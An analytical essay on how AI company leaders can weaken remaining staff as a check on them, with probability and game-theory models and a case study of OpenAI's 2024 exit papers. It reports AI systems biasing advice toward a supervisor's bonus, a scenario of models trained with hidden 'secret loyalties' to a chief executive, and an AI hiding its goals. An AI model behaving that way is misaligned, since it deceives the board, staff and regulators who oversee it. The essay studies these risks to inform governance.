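# How the leaders of an AI company can weaken their remaining staff as a check on them

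## What remaining staff can do to restrain a leader, and five ways to stop them

The leaders of an AI company rely on employees to build, test and release its models, so employees can slow or stop things the leaders want. AI systems now do a growing share of that work, and as a company needs fewer people, restraining its leaders depends more on the employees who stay.

Suppose that the chief executive of an AI company wants its next model to give government customers slanted advice about how to regulate AI, and wants nobody outside to find out. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) can write the training data and run the training. But the company still has twenty people whose jobs involve some part of the change. Four research directors decide what each training run is for, three engineers run the computing clusters, and five security staff control access to the model's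 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Three people approve releases, two accountants see the bill for computing, and one person reads the logs of what the agents did. The other two are lawyers. To make the change secretly, the chief executive needs each of the twenty to help with it, knowingly ignore it or fail to notice it.

The *residual staff* are the employees a company still needs after AI does most of its research and engineering. The *leadership* is the chief executive and the few others who can direct the company's staff, computing power and AI systems. Residual staff are a *check* on the leadership to the extent that they can stop, delay or expose its decisions by refusing, resigning, objecting or reporting.

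Leading AI companies are nowhere near this small, but their work has moved a long way in that direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development, according to a figure cited by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from start to finish while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. Anthropic says the work people still do is mostly judging which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

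Remaining staff who judge or approve a decision can still change it, so losing the people who wrote the code does not by itself remove the check on a leader. Deep enough cuts might. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that with radically fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up deciding whether to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities. Some formal arguments go further, to a leader who needs no human cooperation at all.

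### Four things staff can do

The most direct way for staff to restrain a leader is to refuse to cooperate. Suppose a company has three people who approve releases, and one declines to sign. This blocks the release if all three signatures are required, but if one is enough, the executive only has to find one approver who will sign. Leaders who can rewrite the rule, or hand approval to an AI reviewer, can bypass all three. Refusal therefore works only when the people who refuse are hard to replace, for example because they have a rare skill, hold a password or occupy a post named in the rules.

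AI researchers' bargaining power has come mostly from their skill. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) defines bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. AI staff had a lot of this power because they were hard to replace and a company could not carry on with a skeleton crew. Belfield expected this to change only marginally. But automated research would let a company run with a skeleton crew, so skill now looks like the least durable source of staff power. Researchers still have this power for now. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that the most elite researchers had pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars and "enormous leverage" over their employers. *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (Lovely) argues that the leverage will disappear once AI can do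 the research.

Resignation also deprives the company of the person's skills, and the person leaving can warn the public. When an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning in September 2026, colleagues still at the company endorsed it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. But resignation also removes an objector from the company. Brookings points out that others will replace those who leave, and will often have similar ideas. If so, staff lose little of their power as a check, unless the leaders choose the replacements more carefully than they chose the people who left.

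Objecting inside the company is the easiest of the four actions but, on its own, the weakest, because the executive can listen and carry on. It works when the leadership fears what the objectors may do next, or when the objection reaches somebody who outranks the executive, such as the board. It does sometimes work. According to Curi, OpenAI's president dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised.

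Even staff who are easy to replace can report a leader to someone outside the company. A *whistleblower* is a person who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger in an organisation, though the law protects only some such reports. One accountant who understands an odd computing bill and takes it to a regulator can expose the whole change, even if the company could replace the accountant the same day. As automation makes staff easier to replace, refusal and resignation should therefore lose their force sooner than reporting does. A leader who wants to act unchecked has more and more reason to worry about what staff know and whom they can tell.

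Staff must know what is happening to take any of the four actions, and they may lose that knowledge without anybody planning it. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and they call approval without comprehension meaningless. Someone who approves work based on an AI-written summary would not see a reason to refuse. Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without AI help, and pause the work if they cannot. They designed the audit to catch flawed or misbehaving AI, but it would also help staff notice a change made by a leader.

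Automation could help here too, because AI agents leave extensive logs, as Chan and colleagues note, and a company can monitor them more closely than human researchers would accept being monitored themselves. The one person among the twenty who reads the logs might see more than a hundred colleagues would have seen before automation, provided that the leaders don't choose which logs to show.

It is harder to measure whether people who know would be willing to act. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. Those people could mostly expect to find another well-paid job, so the survey is weak evidence about someone with a fortune still tied up in the company. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With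 Company Leaders*, relayed accounts of discontented staff who suspected that their leaders were too focused on winning the AI race to care about safety, but acting on such a suspicion may end a career.

Staff who are willing to resist a leader also need to hold useful posts and be able to act together. The essay *Ten people on the inside* imagines ten employees at a careless AI company who worry seriously about catastrophe. In a discussion headed *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, a reader objected that the essay far overestimates how much influence such people would have. Ten worried engineers who have no say over releases may achieve less than three release approvers who agree beforehand not to sign. Willing staff can find each other more easily in a group of twenty than in one of two thousand, but a leader can also watch the smaller group more easily.

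### Five tools

A leader who expects resistance can weaken these requirements, and can mostly do it with measures that companies already take for good reasons.

*Loyalty screening* means choosing, promoting or removing people by their expected obedience to a leader rather than their skill or reliability. It reduces the chance that any of the twenty will be willing to act. An AI company has a sound reason to vet its staff for security, since one spy with the right access could steal the model's weights. Loyalty screening may involve much the same interviews and background checks, but its purpose is to find out whether a person would say no to the chief executive, not whether they would steal from the company.

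Threats to equity can also make staff less willing to act, because they could lose money by doing so. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Promised equity becomes the employee's own over time through *vesting*, so anyone who leaves early usually forfeits the rest. A *clawback* is harsher, because the company takes back pay or equity that it has already granted or that the employee has already earned. Even equity that nobody takes back can be hard to sell while a company is private, because holders may have to wait for an organised sale, called a *tender offer*, and the company may be able to exclude some of them. These terms ordinarily serve to keep trained people from leaving and to recover pay obtained by fraud. They can also favour staff. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks of top researchers, and a person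 whose equity has safely vested has less to lose by speaking.

Confidentiality agreements come in two forms. A *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA) forbids revealing specified information, while a *non-disparagement clause* forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts. Both hinder reporting outside the company, and a broad NDA can also stop colleagues from comparing notes and so from acting together. Companies need NDAs to protect trade secrets, and NDAs may also help safety work. When current and former AI staff asked in 2024 for freer ways to raise concerns, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam replied, as TIME reported, that safety work depends on people trusting each other to keep confidences. This is a reasonable defence of NDAs but a poor one of non-disparagement clauses, because public facts are not confidences. It is weaker still when the penalty is the loss of vested equity,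 as in the OpenAI exit papers that Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe.

Leaders can also weaken staff by the way they arrange the work. *Rotation* moves people between posts periodically, so that they do not build lasting ties or knowledge in one place. A *need-to-know rule* gives each person only the information their own task requires. Staff then know less about the company's plans and about each other. In the example, one research director might see a list of questions about AI regulation and another a list of preferred answers, and neither would have much cause for alarm. The same measures also prevent fraud and limit what a spy can learn. Splitting duties can even strengthen a check, if two people must then approve something that one person could previously do alone.

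Finally, a leader can automate the posts whose holders are most likely to resist, and so no longer depend on people who are hard to replace. A leader may also want to do this to save money and time, and sometimes to improve quality. Anthropic, for example, estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The replacement might not obey. In a simulation that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described, Claude kept raising a safety concern after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. But the leadership also decides how the company trains the replacement.

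### Telling the two uses apart

Each tool has an honest use, so learning that a company has adopted one settles very little. It is more useful to ask whether the tool also blocks reports to people with authority to act, such as a board, a regulator or a court, and whether it hurts those who object more than other staff.

An NDA can keep a model's design from competitors and still let an employee show it to a regulator in confidence. Such an agreement protects the trade secret without weakening staff as a check on leaders. Banning disclosure to regulators as well adds little protection against competitors. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, argue that lawmakers can protect whistleblowers without exposing trade secrets. If they are right, the usual justification for the wider ban fails. Whether employees should be free to talk to journalists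 is a harder question, because journalists have no authority to act and may publish what a regulator would keep private. Achiam's complaint was about employees who go public, so one can accept it and still want employees to be free to go to a regulator.

Checking whether a company is targeting objectors requires comparing them with other staff who broke the same rules. A company is enforcing a rule against falsifying results if it claws back equity from everyone who did so, but not if it claws back equity only from the critics among them. Outsiders often cannot make this comparison. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and all three had regularly posted about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the posts played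 any part without knowing how the company treated other people who broke the same rules.

A tool can also pass both questions and still weaken staff as a check on leaders, so the test is better at identifying abuse than at measuring harm. Ordinary vesting, for example, applies to everybody and doesn't forbid reporting, but an employee three months away from a large payout may well keep quiet.

The test is hard to apply to automation. If the company automates the log reader's job, nobody is left to make a report, even though the company has not blocked one. For a post like this, the main questions are whether another person took over the duty to report along with the work, and whether the company automated posts with the power to object before others that were just as easy to automate. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how many researchers they have and what permissions they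 give AI systems. If a company broke those records down by post, an auditor could see which jobs it automated first.

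## Formal arguments about loyalty, silence and small numbers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a leader could one day do without human cooperation altogether. The paper is about how a few people could use AI to seize a country. Much of it concerns heads of state and armies, but some concerns the staff of AI companies.

They start from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. They then suppose that AI will come to do such work better than the best human experts, so that a leader could replace these people, and that leaders could make the AI loyal to themselves alone. They don't expect such loyalty by default, because many people will want AI to follow the law and ordinary ethics, but they do expect leaders to push for it and sometimes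 get it. If all of this holds, a leader no longer has to worry that people will refuse illegal or unethical orders, which has limited leaders throughout history.

One of their scenarios takes place inside an AI company. The company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but the managers refuse, saying these would hurt productivity. The system will therefore carry out orders that are unethical but legal. One such order would be to give the next model a *secret loyalty*, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person while appearing to serve everybody. That model could then pass the loyalty on to its successor. The chief executive would not need any staff to help with this, whereas the one who wanted slanted advice needed twenty people.

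Any remaining staff would also find it harder to notice a secret loyalty. Forethought expects companies to restrict access to their strongest models as the models become more dangerous, while chief executives could demand unmonitored access for themselves. Employees would then have to look for the loyalty with weaker tools than those used to create it.

The argument explicitly assumes AI much more capable than any that existed in 2025. It is least certain for the period when a company has replaced only some of its staff. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave several reasons why a chief executive might be caught. An employee might run an unplanned test or look through the records of the training data. Someone might examine a stored copy of the model five years later, using a method that did not exist when the company trained it. Davidson also thought that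 asking staff to keep quiet about a coup would backfire, because employees are part of wider society and talk. Most of these obstacles depend on people, so they weaken as the company's staff shrinks.

A leader might not need to replace everyone, though. Davidson argued that a coup could succeed if a tenth of an automated army obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing. By the same reasoning, a company's leader may only need the staff in a few posts to obey and everyone else to do nothing.

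Forethought recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after a company could replace them, and that separate human teams control separate stages of the work. But the leader whom these measures would restrain has to agree to them. Forethought argues that many leaders may be opportunists, who would take power if it came easily but would not work to get it, so early safeguards could stop them even if a determined leader could dismantle those safeguards. This seems right about a leader who gradually becomes tempted to take power, but the safeguards offer much less protection against one who already picks staff for their obedience.

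### Concentration without a plot

Influence can also pass to a few people without anybody wanting it to. Skilled engineers cost far more than AI that does the same work, and where the AI is better, people who must read and approve each step slow it down. A company that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't, and its shareholders may ask why. Staff can also lose influence while staying on the payroll if the company routes the important work around them. At present, dozens or hundreds of people may see a major release reasonably well, and several see even a small change. Automation cuts those numbers whatever the leader's motives. Boards, auditors and regulators also lose their view of the company if AI takes over its logging, analysis and incident reports.

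This argument doesn't assume a loyal AI or an ambitious leader, so it is easier to accept than Forethought's. It also establishes less, because leaders who end up with unusual influence may never misuse it. Even if they don't, an outsider can threaten or bribe three people more easily than three hundred, and three people are less likely to talk a leader out of a foolish plan.

Automation might instead increase the number of people involved, at least for a while. AI lets each employee get more done, which can make hiring more attractive. In other industries, employment has often grown this way before falling steeply once machines could do nearly all of the work. The growth may be brief in AI research, where each additional researcher tends to add less than the one before. Companies could check whether it is happening by tracking staff counts, as Chan and colleagues want them to.

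A company could also use some of its cheap AI labour to audit its own decisions, and keep more people to direct the audits. This is technically possible if the AI is trustworthy enough, but the leaders decide whether to do it and who reads the results. They have one selfish reason to want it, which is that a rival or a government can more easily take over a company when it only has to push aside a handful of people.

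### The arithmetic of small numbers

Suppose that *n* people know about a plan, and that each of them would object with probability *q*, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody objects is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one person objects is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 2%, a leader who needs 200 people will almost certainly meet an objection, but one who needs ten probably won't. The last column shows what happens if the leader halves *q* by vetting people for loyalty.

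| People who know | Chance of an objection, *q* = 2% | Chance of an objection, *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 87% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 10 | 18% | 9.6% |

When *q* is small, the chance that at least one person objects depends mostly on *n* times *q*, the expected number of objectors. Halving the willingness of twenty people therefore has almost the same effect as removing ten of them. To get that chance down to 18% by vetting alone, a leader with 200 people would have to cut each person's willingness from 2% to about 0.1%, and it is hard to imagine an interview that could do that. Once automation has cut the group to twenty, halving *q* is enough, so loyalty screening becomes much more useful to a leader as the staff shrinks. A need-to-know rule reduces *n*, which counts only the people who know about the plan.

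The 2% is only an illustration, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If *q* were 20%, even ten people would produce at least one objection 89% of the time.

The formula also holds only if people decide independently, which they rarely do. Suppose the 200 people belong to ten teams of twenty, and each team acts as a block with a 2% chance of objecting. The chance of any objection is then 18%, the same as for ten individuals. A large company whose staff follow their colleagues may therefore restrain its leader no better than a tiny one.

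Leaders can exploit people's tendency to take silence for agreement. In the AXRP interview, Davidson described a tactic from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, a book about military coups. The plotters call the senior officers to a meeting and announce that everyone present has already agreed. Each officer sees that nobody protests and concludes that the others support the coup, though most of them may be privately opposed and drawing the same conclusion. A chief executive could do much the same in a meeting of twelve people. But if one person objects openly, the others who are opposed learn that they aren't alone, and several may object too.

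One objection may also not be enough, because a board might dismiss a single complaint as a grudge and act only when a second person confirms it. With *q* at 2%, the chance of at least two objectors is 91% among 200 people and under 2% among ten. Small groups do far worse on this measure than when one objector is enough.

A small staff looks like a stronger check when each member holds a veto, as when release approvers must all sign, because an objector then doesn't have to persuade a board. Such people may also be more willing to object, because they cannot tell themselves that someone else will do it. For ten people to match the large group's 98% chance of at least one objection, each would need about a one-in-three chance of objecting. That is a lot to ask of an ordinary employee, but perhaps not of someone whose signature is needed to put a dangerous model into use.

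### What it costs to speak

The probability *q* summarises decisions that individual people make, and an inequality can describe each decision. An employee speaks if

*V* > *pL* + *C*

*V* is the value the employee places on speaking, *p* is the chance of punishment, *L* is the loss from punishment, and *C* covers losses that come whether or not the employee is punished, such as lawyer's fees and lost friendships. It helps to express *V*, *L* and *C* in money, though people don't really calculate them this way.

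Suppose the employee has $2 million of equity at stake, sees a 25% chance of losing it by speaking, and expects $50,000 of other costs. The expected cost of speaking is then $550,000. An employee who would give up at most $300,000 to expose the plan would stay silent, but would speak if the chance of losing the equity were below 12.5%.

*V* depends partly on whether speaking up would work. Someone who would pay $3 million to stop a plan, but thinks a complaint has only a 10% chance of stopping it, should value complaining at about $300,000. A leader can therefore quieten staff without threatening anyone, just by convincing them that objections change nothing.

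The inequality probably understates the effect of a large threat, because losing nearly everything is worse than the expected loss suggests. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's well-being. On that assumption, an employee who has $2.2 million, with $2 million of it at stake, would pay about $990,000 to eliminate a 25% risk of losing the $2 million, almost twice the expected loss of $500,000.

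Employees act on their own estimate of the chance of punishment, which may be wrong. Suppose a company has a clause that lets it take back equity, and its leaders would never dare to use it, but the staff put the chance that they will at 25%. Everyone whose *V* is below $550,000 keeps quiet. The company punishes nobody, so nothing happens that could correct the staff's mistake, and the leaders give up nothing to get the silence. A threat to vested equity like the one in OpenAI's exit papers could work this way even if the company never took any shares. A company that says it has never used such a clause has not shown that the clause is harmless.

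A bluff of this kind is fragile. If one person speaks and keeps the equity, the others will lower their estimate of *p*, and some will then find it worth speaking. The leadership therefore has a strong reason to punish the first objector, even when the punishment does more harm than the objection did. Staff who speak together can also lower *p* for one another if losing them all would do the company too much harm, a protection that automation removes.

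Some people would speak out whatever they stood to lose, so a leader who fears them can't rely on threats to their equity and has to avoid hiring them. Vetting therefore complements equity, because it screens out these few people while the threat of losing equity keeps the rest quiet.

### Why a leader might choose the less able person

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why a ruler might vet for loyalty even though it means turning away good people. Its central idea is that an able subordinate is better at recognising when the ruler is weak, and so at knowing when to change sides. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

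Suppose, for example, that a board wants to dismiss a chief executive and asks a research director for support. Half of such boards are strong and have an 80% chance of succeeding, and the other half are weak and have a 10% chance. The director gains the equivalent of $10 million by backing a board that succeeds, and loses the equivalent of $20 million by backing one that fails.

An able director can tell whether the board is strong. Backing a strong board is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or $4 million on average, so the able director changes sides when the board is strong. A less able director can't tell and knows only the average chance of success, 45%. Backing the board then has an expected value of 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 20, a loss of $6.5 million, so this director always stays loyal to the chief executive. Hiring the less able director therefore makes the chief executive's job safer, but the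 company's research is worse.

Hiring the able director becomes riskier for the chief executive as strong challenges become more common, so leaders under threat have the most reason to prefer mediocre directors. This holds only up to a point. In the example, if more than about four in five challenges were strong, even a poor judge would be better off changing sides.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two authors described their work as a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. The mechanism carries over to companies, but the stakes are lower. An ousted chief executive usually loses a job, while a dictator may lose their life. A company full of mediocre people can also lose its market to a better company.

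Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reached a similar result with a different model. A person's *outside option* is what they would have if they left, such as another job offer. In each round of the model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the ruler's chance of staying in power. The subordinate also does another job, such as running economic policy, and the ruler decides whether to hire someone good at it. If the ruler falls, the next one may hire a subordinate who is out of work. Able people have better prospects under the next ruler, so they have less reason to protect the current one.

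In Zakharov's model, rulers who care about performance hire abler people and fall sooner. Rulers choose less able people more often when they put more weight on the future or gain less from competence. Zakharov notes that the model fits the observation that long-lasting rulers do not achieve better economic results, although many other theories would fit it too.

Top AI researchers resemble the able subordinates in this model. A rival company would quickly hire them, so they lose little if their chief executive loses power or dismisses them, and their *L* in the speaking-out inequality is small. If rival companies automate their research too, those job offers will stop and *L* will grow, even if no company changes a contract. Automation elsewhere in the industry could therefore make a company's staff more obedient.

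*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* gives a rival account of why rulers fear competent armies. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to save the ruler from an uprising, even if it never plans a coup itself. It becomes loyal only when the rebels are radicals who threaten everyone in the regime. Similarly, a research team that any new chief executive would keep may do nothing when a board or a regulator moves against the present one, even if the team never plots against them. Shared equity could change this, because a team that would lose its wealth if the company collapsed has a reason to defend its leaders against an outside investigation.

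A leader's preference for loyalty can also reinforce itself. Egorov and Sonin's later *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator who represses opponents. Repression makes the dictator safer for now but gives them more to lose later, so they put loyalty even further ahead of competence. The regime then makes worse decisions, and better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop them. A chief executive who has wrongly punished one whistleblower is in a similar but milder position, because they have more to hide and more reason to surround themselves with people who won't look for it.

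### When AI supplies the ability

In all of these models, a leader who wants more loyal staff has to accept less able ones. AI could remove most of that tradeoff. If AI does the research well whoever is in charge of it, the company loses little by having an obedient research director instead of a brilliant one. This corresponds to the case in Zakharov's model where competence brings a smaller payoff, and rulers in that case hire less able people more often. A leader who hires flatterers would also lose less ground to competing companies than they would now.

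People still do some of the work, so leaders still lose something by choosing staff for loyalty over competence. Anthropic says, for instance, that its staff still judge which results to trust. A leader who fills those posts with loyal people who judge poorly may ship a broken model. Researchers who judge well could gain bargaining power for a time, since a mistake by one of them would misdirect the work of thousands of AI agents.

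The leader also needs the AI to be loyal. Some evidence suggests that current methods make AI lean slightly towards whoever is in charge, without anyone asking for it. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) gave eight models the same facts about a fictional company and asked whether it should cut an investment. The instructions told every model to be objective, but two sentences varied, so that the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached a target. Operating income was just above the target in half of the trials and just below it in the other half, where a cut could secure the bonus.

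Being just below the target raised the average recommended cut by 8.1% of the budget when the model reported to the chief executive, 4.3% when it reported to the auditor and 3.5% when it reported to the board. The difference between the chief executive and the auditor was only weakly significant, but the difference from the other two combined was clearer. The effect disappeared when the purchase could not affect the bonus. In a follow-up with four models, the effect was about three times as large when the bonus went to the model's supervisor as when it went to another executive.

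The effect is modest, and most of the eight models were small or old by the time the results appeared. Three of them, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed no significant response to the bonus even when they reported to the chief executive. Biasing a budget recommendation is also very different from helping to deceive a board, and developers can train models to refuse such orders. But So and Imas show that a leader may get some loyalty from AI just by having it report to them. A human finance director might have the same bias, but their colleagues could have different ones, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of one model with the same bias.

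A leader who wants much more loyalty than this faces the old trade-off in a new form, because an AI that can hide its loyalty to the chief executive from everyone else might also be able to hide its own goals from the chief executive. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that this should deter a rational leader, since even a one in twenty chance of handing power to a hostile AI is a terrible gamble for someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced. He argued that the company could have better tests than any outsider and could train the AI to pass only the outsiders' tests, and that a leader willing to release the model at all has already accepted much of the risk. But he agreed that a leader worried about hostile AI would hesitate to spread it quickly through an army, which a coup might require.

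To settle such doubts, a leader would want skilled people to test the AI. Anyone skilled enough to find a hidden loyalty could also find the one the leader had ordered.

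## OpenAI's exit papers and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI says it never took anyone's equity, but the leaked contracts show how a company can use the threat of losing it to keep people quiet.

### How the papers worked

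OpenAI paid its staff partly in *profit participation units*, which entitle the holder to a share of the company's future profits. Many employees got more of their pay this way than in salary. They held the units through a company called Aestas, under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). A quarter of each grant vested after a year, and the rest monthly over the next three years. But even vested units were hard to sell, because nobody could transfer them without the company's consent. In practice, employees could sell only at tender offers, and OpenAI decided when to hold one, at what price, and who could take part.

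By June 2024 OpenAI had held only three of these offers in about three years, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Former employees usually sold months after current ones. In at least two of the offers they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. Under those limits, someone who resigned with $6 million of units would have needed three offers to sell them all, while a colleague who stayed could have sold the same amount in one. OpenAI could also have excluded the former employee from any of the three.

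People who had joined competitors had to sell through separate private deals. OpenAI said it had to give every seller in an offer the same information, which had included unannounced details of its negotiations with Microsoft. That is a sensible reason to exclude a rival's employees, but it doesn't explain the lower limit for everyone else who had left.

The Aestas agreement also required anyone who left to sign a *release of claims*, which is normally a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. Companies often ask for one in return for severance pay. At OpenAI, people who didn't deliver a release within 60 days lost all their units, including the vested ones. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so employees who accepted these rules when they joined could not know what they would later have to sign.

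Besides a promise not to sue, the release that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned banned them from making disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party in a way likely to harm the company's reputation. The ban had no end date and no exception for criticism based on public facts. They also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except close family, lawyers, accountants and tax advisers. If they broke these promises, OpenAI could claim damages and legal costs and take back the equity, so people who signed could still lose their equity by speaking out later.

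In return, employees received only the vested units they already had. Most people who left seem to have got much the same papers, but only those who refused to sign or later spoke out stood to lose anything.

The release let people give information to state and federal agencies, but they gave up any money they might have won from OpenAI as a result. The threat therefore mainly affected people who wanted to warn the public, although whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator in 2024 that the company's agreements still discouraged reports to agencies.

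The secrecy helped OpenAI because people who had signed could not warn their former colleagues about the clause, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was content or had promised to keep quiet. Most employees learned of the clause only after they had decided to leave, so it could not discourage them from resigning, but it did affect what they said afterwards.

### The pressure to sign

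Employees had 60 days to deliver a release, but the document became void unless they signed it within seven days. Anyone who missed that deadline needed OpenAI to send another copy. Vox found two cases in which the company sent papers that expired after a week. When one employee asked for another week to review them, OpenAI insisted on a signature within seven days. It told another employee, who wanted two more weeks, that failing to sign could affect their equity. Vox reported that most people gave in.

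One former employee refused to sign the first version and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units, but warned in new papers that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers. If he still refused, he would keep the units but have no way to sell them while OpenAI remained private, and the company could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

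Exclusion is a milder threat than cancellation, because the units might become saleable if the company listed its shares, but he could have waited years for that. OpenAI did not file confidentially for a listing until June 2026, and CTech reported on another tender offer after that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 and also refused to sign. According to Time, about $2 million in equity was at stake. Kokotajlo estimated that it was about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

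In terms of the speaking-out inequality, Kokotajlo valued his freedom to speak at roughly $2 million or more, since he seems to have expected to lose that much by keeping it. Most people would probably value it much less, especially if they had no particular criticism in mind.

According to Sizzltek Wiki's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept his equity. By then the exit papers had become a public scandal, and OpenAI might not have let him keep it without that attention. His case does show why a company would want everybody to sign. He still had to keep the company's confidential information secret, but he had made no new promise on leaving, so he could tell people that he had refused. Hundreds of former employees who signed could not mention the agreement. In June he joined other current and former AI staff in signing the "Right to Warn" letter,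 which asked for protection for people who raise concerns.

### What happened in May 2024

Vox broke the story on Friday 17 May. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described the lifelong ban on criticism, the ban on acknowledging the agreement and the threat to vested equity.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X the next day that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

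On 22 May Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement on 10 April 2023, and its signature page had only his signatures. Jason Kwon, who signed as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed an exit letter that required an employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units. The release had the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, on it. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month before.

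The signatures are stronger evidence against Kwon than against Altman. A chief executive can sign a long agreement drafted by lawyers without reading all of it, and Altman may not have known what departing staff were being told. A plain sentence in a short letter, like the one Kwon signed, is much harder to overlook. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge and did not get a direct answer. Whether Altman knew affects how far to trust him, but former employees faced the same threat either way.

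Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions from staff at a company meeting the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released most former employees from it, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported.

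The company made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to disparage the employee. People with such agreements may still not be free to criticize the company. They were probably fairly senior, since most people got the standard papers, and senior people tend to know more that the public would want to hear.

Even people whom OpenAI had released from its non-disparagement agreement could be unsure what they were allowed to say. One of them, who had left when OpenAI was still only a non-profit, wrote about this in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that tried to establish who was still bound. OpenAI had sent this person an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement. They did not discuss their release until the company gave them permission.

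OpenAI took about another month to change its rules on selling equity. Former employees had noticed that the company could buy their units at "fair market value" whenever it liked. They had told the tax authorities that the units were worth $0 when granted, so some asked whether OpenAI could now take them for nothing. The worry was understandable, although a unit worth nothing when granted may be worth a lot years later. OpenAI replied that it had never forced anyone to sell for $0.

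In June OpenAI promised not to force anyone to sell their equity. It also gave current and former employees the same sales limit and let people who worked for competitors take part in its tender offers, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Current employees would still come first if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI used the looser rules in a tender offer that December.

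OpenAI gave up its main threat within a week of the first article, probably in part because of pressure from its own staff. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company. One employee who resigned in early June wrote in a company Slack channel, tagging Altman, that leadership's responses had completely broken their trust. Bad publicity may have mattered as much as the staff's anger. But in 2024 OpenAI still needed hundreds of skilled people to keep coming to work. A company that has automated most of its research could worry much less about a staff revolt.

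### Could OpenAI have enforced the terms?

A contract normally requires each side to give the other something. OpenAI offered only units that the employee had already earned, so if those units were the employee's property, the promise of silence may not have been binding. The employees had another good argument. They had agreed to deliver a release of claims, which most people would take to mean giving up lawsuits and would not expect to include a lifelong ban on criticism.

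OpenAI could have argued that employees had accepted from the start that even vested units would lapse without a release acceptable to the company, and that keeping them was therefore a real benefit. The Aestas agreement listed a few rights that the release could not take away, but the right to criticise OpenAI was not among them.

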